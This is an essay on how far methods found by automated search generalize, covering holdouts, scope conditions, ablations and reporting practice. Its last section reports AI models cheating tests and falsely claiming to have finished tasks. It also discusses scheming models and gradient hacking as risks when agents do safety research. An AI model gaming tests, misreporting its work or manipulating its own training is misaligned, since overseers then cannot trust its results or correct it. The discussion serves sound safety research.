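If a method fails unexpectedly and the team has ruled out mundane causes such as a bad port, the prerequisite was not enough. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. Researchers considered monkeys a good model because the part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in monkeys and humans. But when they gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused no observed harm in monkeys, the drug set off a catastrophic immune reaction. A likely explanation is that the human cells driving the reaction carry CD28 while the equivalent monkey cells do not, so the matching receptor was not enough to predict how humans would respond.

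An unexpected success helps users, but it also suggests that the explanation of the method is wrong. If label correction works on hard code even though the untrained student is barely better than chance there, the method can't depend on the student's overall accuracy. The student may be accurate on the few examples where the teacher is wrong, or another part of the method may be producing the improvement. If the team counts the result as a win and leaves the scope condition unchanged, the condition will be too strict, and the team will no longer know why the method fails in the other domains.

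A team can recover from a wrong prediction by finding a new explanation and testing it on other domains. The same pharmacology paper describes how Akira Endo did this with compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. Compactin blocks an enzyme involved in making cholesterol. It worked well in mammalian cell cultures but had virtually no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and Endo's company effectively stopped developing it.

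Endo kept studying compactin and found that rat livers respond by making more of the enzyme, which cancels the drug's effect. This suggested that compactin would work in species that don't compensate this way. Later experiments in dogs and monkeys showed a significant effect. Endo's explanation was made to fit the rat results, but the support for it came from animals that nobody had used to develop it.

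### Predicting from a model's internals

No large study seems to have tested ablation-based forecasts for methods found by search. The closest evidence comes from two studies of trained models that tested whether a model's internals, observed on familiar data, can predict its behavior on unfamiliar data.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to judge strings of parentheses. A model could get every training example right with either of two rules:

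- **Counting:** a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.
- **Nesting:** the numbers must be equal, and at no point may there have been more closing than opening parentheses.

The models had one to three layers and also differed in training settings and random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested which rule each model had learned by giving it 1,000 strings like ")(", which are valid under the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

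They tried to predict whether a model would reject the new strings from its attention heads, the components that control which earlier symbols a model uses. Some heads reliably separated the positions where a familiar string broke the nesting rule from the positions where it didn't. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of all the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

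Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out models. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the same measure as the c-statistic for clinical models. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Predictor | Held-out models, familiar training settings | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
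| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A model's training settings, such as its number of layers, were the best predictor when the same settings had appeared in the data used to fit the predictions. For new settings, they were hardly better than chance, while the attention heads kept some of their predictive power. Similarly, a list of model families on which a method has worked is a good guide to those families but may be of little help with a new one. For a new family, it is more useful to measure a prerequisite of the method.

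A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A related kind of head predicted which models would follow the grammatical structure of unfamiliar sentences, though less well than in the first experiment. Based on the published rates, about 45 of the 59 models with the head did so, compared with 8 of the 20 without it.

In ablations, Li and colleagues forced all the attention heads in the parentheses models to spread their attention evenly. In models with one type of nesting head, this weakened the nesting rule on new strings, as expected if the heads helped carry it out. Surprisingly, it strengthened the rule in models with another type. Heads of this second type predicted nesting about as well as the first, even though they worked against the rule.

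A pattern can reliably predict a method's failures without causing them. The difference matters if a team wants to repair the method. For example, giving the student some training on code first should help if weak zero-shot predictions cause the failure on code, but it may not if they only accompany the real cause.

Predicting from patterns alone also requires many examples. Li and colleagues had 270 models, but a team with one finished method must rely on understanding how it works. An automated search, however, produces dozens or hundreds of methods, so researchers could check whether the ones that use untrained predictions fail on code more often than the rest.

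The other study, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), put more weight on causes. It predicted whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, would be correct. In one of its five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. To solve this systematically, the model must check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Researchers had already located where the model represents the results of these two checks.

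The most successful technique, counterfactual simulation, takes an internal result that the model computed for a new question and inserts it while the model processes familiar questions that it answered correctly. If the answers change as the known solution requires, the model has probably handled the new question properly too.

Huang and colleagues tested this under ten changes to the inputs, such as typos, other languages and distracting text. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten settings and improved AUROC by an average of 13.84% over earlier approaches. When they changed the currency format in the price task, it scored 0.86, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.63.

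The method had less of an advantage where researchers understood the mechanism poorly. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it predicted failures no better than the model's confidence did. The questions share a format but have no common solution, so the method had little to check.

Huang and colleagues also found that some internal features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, a component of a searched method may be essential but work in every domain. Its prerequisite is then always present and can't predict a failure. The component whose ablation has the largest effect is a good place to start looking, but its prerequisite can help predict failures only if it varies between domains.

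Both studies support the general approach, but a method differs from a trained model. In each domain, it interacts with a new student, new data and new training code, any of which could change how it works.

### What ablations miss

One objection is that ablations on the development domain describe only that domain, and Li and colleagues' results support it. Forcing attention to be even lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Someone who ran the ablations only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

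Two possible prerequisites may also always occur together in the development domain. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which every doctor in a translation model's training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to "doctor" or to "male", and no test on that data can show which. If the student's untrained predictions are accurate on all the short chat questions and none of the long ones, ablations on chat can't show whether the method needs accurate predictions or short questions. The team needs a domain with long questions on which the student's untrained predictions are accurate.

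Components can also compensate for one another. Suppose a method has two ways to detect wrong labels, and either one alone produces the full gain of 10 points. Removing just one doesn't reduce the gain because the other still works. Single ablations would therefore make both look unimportant, even though removing both would eliminate the gain. Li and colleagues suspect that their models had similar backup components, which worked on familiar strings but became unreliable on new ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

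Researchers can partly solve this by removing components in pairs. A method with five components has 10 pairs, but one with 30 has 435, so for complicated methods they would have to choose pairs that seem to do the same job. Neither removing pairs nor improving the ablations can guarantee that a component will behave the same way elsewhere. The forecast is still useful because some of its predictions should turn out wrong if the ablations were misleading.

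### The extrapolator's circle

A deeper objection is what the philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To forecast that a method will work in a new domain, a team has to know that the relevant mechanism operates there. But if the team can find that out only by studying the method in the new domain, it will already know whether the method works and won't need the forecast.

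*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a simple version. Suppose that in one population X causes Y through Z. To learn whether X also causes Y in a second population, we might check that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. But those two facts would answer the question by themselves, so the first population would be irrelevant.

Steel replies that partial knowledge of the new population can be enough. He proposes a method called comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the whole mechanism in the population they can study, then compare the two populations only at the stages where important differences are likely. If all of the cause's influence passes through one late stage, they may need to compare only that stage, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

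*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, explains Steel's main example. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mold, cause cancer in rats but did not appear to in mice. Scientists could not ethically feed aflatoxins to people to find out which animal was the better guide, so they compared how the three species process them. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Scientists could therefore conclude that rats were the better model for humans without tracing the whole path to cancer in people.

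Khosrowi thinks this works less well for predicting the effects of something new. People had already eaten aflatoxins, and scientists knew that those who had were more likely to get liver cancer, but not whether aflatoxins or hepatitis B was the cause. For a policy that nobody has tried, there is no such evidence. If no one in a region has ever received a free bed net, data from that region can't show whether people would hang the nets properly or whether properly hung nets would reduce malaria there.

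Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents whether they would sleep under the nets or use them for fishing. The answers might be unreliable, but relying on them would be better than assuming the two regions are alike.

Measuring the untrained student's accuracy on code is a test of this kind, since it examines one input to the method without running the rest. Label correction also has a late stage of the kind Steel recommends checking, because the method affects the student only through the corrected labels, apart from the usual effects of training. Before training anything, a team could produce those labels for 200 code problems and compare them with the right answers. This check would be more reliable because it would catch problems that the first measurement misses, such as a bad estimate of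 the teacher's errors. But it requires running half the method, which leaves less to predict.

The circle is less of a problem for AI researchers than for toxicologists, because AI researchers can usually run the method in the new domain afterward. They make the prediction mainly to test their explanation of how the method works, and it can provide that test even if running the method would have been just as easy.

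The difficulty returns when people supervise a model on tasks where nobody has reliable answers, which is the situation weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for. A team then can't measure whether the method worked or how accurate the untrained model is. It would have to use signs that require no labels, such as whether the model's preferences stay the same when the prompt is reworded. A model can be consistently wrong, so the team would first have to check how well consistency tracks accuracy on tasks with known answers, and then assume that the relationship holds on tasks without them.

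## What each interpretation changes in the report

In the earlier example of a series of holdouts, a search on model family A produced a method that gained 20 points over the baseline on the near holdout that helped select it and 18 points on fresh questions, but lost 5 points on family B, a distant holdout. Suppose the search tried 150 candidates. The team that ran it could honestly report these scores in three different ways, depending on what it learned afterward.

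### Three reports of one result

Suppose the team runs a second search on families A, C and D, and the new method gains 16 points on A and 14 on B, which that search never used. The first method's limit was avoidable, so the team should report overfitting:

> Our method scored 5 points below the baseline on model family B, which we did not use in the search. It was the best of 150 candidates developed on family A, where it gained 18 points on fresh questions. A later search found a method that works on both families, so we think the first search fitted peculiarities of family A. We recommend the later method.

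The report omits the 20-point gain because it helped select the method. The gain persisted on fresh questions for family A, so the score on family B reveals the problem. If the gain had disappeared on those fresh questions, that would have been the main result. Readers can use the number of candidates to estimate how much selection inflated the gain by chance.

Now suppose the team finds no such method, but notices that the first one relies on a model's stated confidence, which is accurate in family A and misleading in family B. The team sets a threshold and records forecasts for six more families, which all turn out right. It can then claim a narrow domain:

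> Our method, the best of 150 candidates, is for models whose stated confidence is accurate. A model passes our check if, on questions with known answers, at least 80% of the first 200 answers it calls near-certain are right. Family A passes, and the method gained 18 points there on fresh questions. Family B fails, and the method lost 5 points there. We set the threshold after seeing both results. We then predicted that the method would fail on three of six further families, and it failed on exactly those three.

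A random guess would have named the right three families 1 time in 20, so the forecast is decent evidence for the condition.

If the team has done neither follow-up, the matter is undecided:

> Our method, the best of 150 candidates, scored 18 points above the baseline on fresh questions for family A and 5 points below it on family B, the only other family we tried. We do not know why it failed there. It uses the model's stated confidence, which may have contributed, but we have not tested this. We make no claim about other families.

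Most teams with a single failure on a distant holdout are in this position. They will be tempted to turn the remark about confidence into a scope condition, which would sound more useful, but the only evidence for it would be the failure it explains.

The weak-to-strong results also do not settle which interpretation is right, and Anthropic's public summary mostly presents them as unsettled. Anthropic wrote that the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 might reflect "limitations of this early trial" and that the agents' methods might not work elsewhere. It did not claim that the methods work within a particular domain, but the summary leads with the development score of 0.97.

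### What every report should disclose

The team should list every far holdout it ran, including any it considers broken. If a method does nothing and a team tries it on five new families, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 23% chance of at least one apparent success. The team could then report only the family where the method seemed to work and present it as the method's domain.

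The team should also say when it fixed the scope condition, since a far test can refute only a condition that already exists. And it should say who had seen which scores, because both people and agents can carry information from a holdout back into a search. For the narrow-domain report, a small table would be enough:

| Material | Who saw the scores, and when | What the scores influenced |
|---|---|---|
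| Near holdout, family A | Agents and team, throughout | Every candidate and the choice of winner |
| Fresh questions, family A | Team, after the search | Nothing |
| Family B | Team, after the search | The scope condition and its threshold |
| Six further families | Team, after recording its forecasts | Nothing |

In their study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues label the unseen benchmark a validation set and the Petri audits the test. Their agents also had to write a short paper about each method before training, covering its motivation, objective, data and settings but no results. The system froze this text and reused it word for word after scoring, so that nobody could rewrite the reasoning to fit the score. A monitoring model rejected papers that didn't match the code. Adding a line to each paper about where the method is expected to fail would take almost no effort.

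Complete records take little effort to keep when agents do the work. Wen and colleagues point out that agents log every negative result and dead end by default, whereas researchers usually publish only what worked. Few people will read a log of 150 candidates, but a team can release it with a summary so that anyone who doubts the summary can check it.

Publishing a far holdout lets the next search use it. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, searched the web before each proposal. Gallego advises against choosing holdouts from a short public list, since a model can write a special case for every entry. For example, a cryptographic transform might use one of a few standard moduli, such as 3329, 8380417 or 12289. Nobody could write special cases for every problem size in a range of 100,000, so a team can publish how it draws problem sizes and still draw a fresh one for the next search.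 But model families are also a short public list, so a team that names its far families should expect to need new ones.

### Mechanisms as well as rates

Gallego also recommends reporting a mechanism for each failure, not just the share of methods that failed to transfer. In the kernel audit, the plain failure rate was 30%. Leaving out the two kernels that had no headroom lowers it to 26%, and adding the four that passed because of a leak then raises it to 34%. Readers need to know the cause of each result to choose the figure that answers their question.

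Checking only for correct output can also miss failures. Of the nine kernels tuned to the measured configurations, eight gave correct output on the hidden configuration but ran slower than the starting kernel.

An explanation should come with evidence that others can check, like the code or measurements that Gallego's AI grader had to cite. The kernel-writing model's own account of its reasoning was neither required nor enough. Checkable evidence matters because the grader came from the same family as one of the models it graded, and readers can inspect a line of code without trusting the grader. The second, blind grading was also useful because it led Gallego to reclassify one kernel from a leak to a genuine transfer.

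Training methods are harder to grade this way, because no single line of code shows why a model failed to learn something. Evidence of the cause could instead come from a measured prerequisite, an ablation, or a breakdown of the questions the method got wrong. Gallego's list of causes has no entry for unexplained failures, but a list for training methods would need one, and it would probably be used often at first.

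### Constraints on Generality

*Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a 2017 paper by the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, proposes putting this kind of information in a COG statement in the discussion section of every empirical paper. The method section already describes where the sample came from, such as one university's pool of student volunteers. The COG statement adds which broader group the researchers want to draw conclusions about and why the sample represents it.

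The statement covers participants, materials, procedures and historical context. Researchers list the limits they know of, plus any that experts would reasonably suspect, and close with a standard sentence saying they have no reason to think anything else matters. One sample statement concerns bridge players, who were too optimistic before each session but remembered their past results accurately. According to that statement, the same pattern should appear in other games of skill that people play regularly against the same opponents, but it might require a game that also involves luck.

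For a method found by search, the corresponding headings would be models, datasets, training procedure and model generation. A psychologist who names "all adults" as the target population accepts that a replication with any adults is a fair test, and a team that writes "language models" likewise accepts a test on any language model.

*Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) adds that people often can't settle afterward whether a replication was close enough to count, because they can interpret differences in procedure so flexibly. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, complains that when a replication fails, researchers "suddenly remember all the conditions on generality" they had left out.

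One criticism is that a COG statement can widen a claim as well as narrow it, because it prompts researchers to name a population they didn't sample. SORTEE's *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* (2017), an ecologist's response to the proposal, therefore suggests pairing the COG statement with a statement of "scope of inference", which stays closer to the sample. A method report could do the same by separating "where we tested it" from "where we expect it to work". The COG statement's standard closing sentence is also weak, because researchers who never looked for other conditions that matter can truthfully say they have no reason to suspect any.

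Journals have taken up the general idea. Psychological Science's *2019 Submission Guidelines* cited the proposal and told authors to be frank about limits on generality. The Association for Psychological Science's *Manuscript Structure, Style, and Content Guidelines* ask for constraints on generality (COG) in the discussion section, and *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* recommends COG sections for that field. It is less clear how much practice has changed. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 samples from papers published in five British psychology journals between 2021 and 2023. For 13.1% of the samples, the papers did not report which country the participants came from.

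Stating a limit also may not keep a paper's claims within it. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, reviewed 533 articles from four leading medical journals. About 63% of the articles mentioned limits on generalizability, and 52% of those still generalized beyond the people studied. Their totals imply a similar rate, about 56%, among articles that mentioned no limits. The review counted even hedged claims that a treatment "may" help as generalizations, but it did so for both groups.

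Rules about conclusions might work better. The American Medical Association tells authors to limit conclusions to the population their sample represents. In its journal *JAMA*, 19% of articles generalized, compared with 84% in *The Lancet*, though the journals differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Psychological Science (2026) now requires the most important limits to appear in the conclusions and abstract, not just in the discussion. Clarke, Schiavone and Vazire (2023), who studied the limitations social psychologists report, suggest that the field should improve its practices instead of "apologizing for these limitations after the fact". For a searched method, that would mean running another far holdout. At the least, the scope condition belongs in the same sentence as the headline score.

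### The cost of each error

If a team mistakes overfitting for limited scope, people will trust the method inside a domain where it doesn't work, while the opposite mistake will make them lose a useful method. Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes.

Suppose ten groups might adopt a method within its claimed domain. If the claim is true, each group that uses the method gains 3 units of value. If it is false, each loses 9, because the group relied on the method and dropped other precautions. Publishing a false scope claim therefore loses 90 units, and discarding a sound method forgoes 30. The team could also publish the result as undecided, in which case each group loses 1 unit of value by testing the method on its own material before deciding. The total loss is then 10 units whether the claim is true or false, assuming the tests are reliable. The table shows the expected loss from each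 choice.

| Chance that the scope claim is true | Publish with the scope claim | Discard the method | Publish as undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72 | 6 | 10 |
| 60% | 36 | 18 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 10 |

With these numbers, the scope claim is the best choice only if it is at least 89% likely to be true, and discarding is best only if that probability is below 33%. Between those thresholds, the undecided report is best.

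The losses could be much larger for a safety method. If a grader stops detecting dishonest answers, its users see high honesty scores and may not notice anything wrong. If the loss from a false claim were ten times as large, the team would need to be about 99% sure of the claim before publishing it. But if the groups have no way to test the method, the team can only choose between the other two columns, and at 60% it should tell people not to use the method.

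Both errors can last a long time, because nobody gets feedback from a method that everyone has stopped using, and a false scope claim can go uncorrected where failures are hard to see. Publishing the scores and code at least lets someone revive a discarded method later.

### Conditions that users can check

A scope condition protects users only if they can tell whether their case meets it. Users of the bucket kernels can check by counting points, but "Use this on tasks similar to our development tasks" gives users nothing to measure. "Use this only with Qwen models" is easy to check, but it may exclude other models on which the method works and include Qwen models on which it fails.

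Some conditions can be checked in the laboratory but not in deployment. For example, people without labels can't measure the untrained student's accuracy, so a threshold for it is only a warning to them unless the team also offers a substitute, such as the consistency check described earlier.

Even a good check is noisy. A student with a true accuracy of 65% will pass a 70% threshold on 200 examples about 8% of the time. If a company tries ten such tasks, at least one will more likely than not pass by luck. The team can allow for this by recommending a stricter threshold or more examples.

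Users also forget to check, or check once and then change the model. Building the check into the method's code is safest, because it then runs automatically.

### Scope claims written by the agents that ran the search

When AI agents run the search, they can also write the scope condition. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be careful with such claims in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next, more capable model is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even without sabotage by the agents.

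Part of the argument concerns individual results. Some research tasks, such as deciding how far a result carries over to new settings, have no clear criteria for success, and people judge them unreliably. If developers train agents to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and produce more work than anyone can review carefully. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and reviewers can still catch many current errors fairly easily.

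Combining results can go wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the papers all depend on the same unproven assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose scheming and not scheming start out equally likely. Each paper's test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. Ten reassuring results from independent tests reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every test is reassuring 80% of the time regardless. The odds of scheming after ten reassuring results are then

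$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.8^{10}}{0.8^{10}} \approx 0.2$$

which is a probability of about 17%. More papers of the same kind would barely reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to agents that share weights and training data, to human reviewers who share biases, and to research that shares methods and assumptions. In one of their examples, many papers might treat gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, as out of scope. If a new model learns to do it, all of those papers fail at once.

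Chen and colleagues reply that their own setting is safer because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, measures whether a fix works. This is a fair defense of the scores, but a safety assessment needs a statement of where else the method will work, and no benchmark tests that statement.

An agent that ran the search can also easily write a convincing but empty scope condition. In the earlier example, a team that considered 20 irrelevant properties had a 47% chance of finding one that matched its results on five tasks. An agent could easily consider 200, which would raise that chance to 99.8%. Reviewers should therefore give little weight to a condition that an agent wrote after seeing the far scores, however sensible it sounds. They should ask for forecasts on new material that someone else chose.

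Forecasts also make part of the problem easier to supervise, because anyone can check whether a prediction came true. A lab could record how often each agent's scope forecasts are right, though a good record on tasks with known answers would be only indirect evidence about tasks without them. Having a different model write or review the condition should also help. But two models with similar training data may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

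A safety case should also show which scope claims depend on each other. Suppose it relies on three safeguards, and the scope claim for each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three claims are wrong is 0.1%. But if the same agents wrote all three claims, and every safeguard requires the model's stated confidence to be accurate, then one change in the model could disable all of them. The chance of that could be close to 10%, and the safety case should treat the three claims as one.
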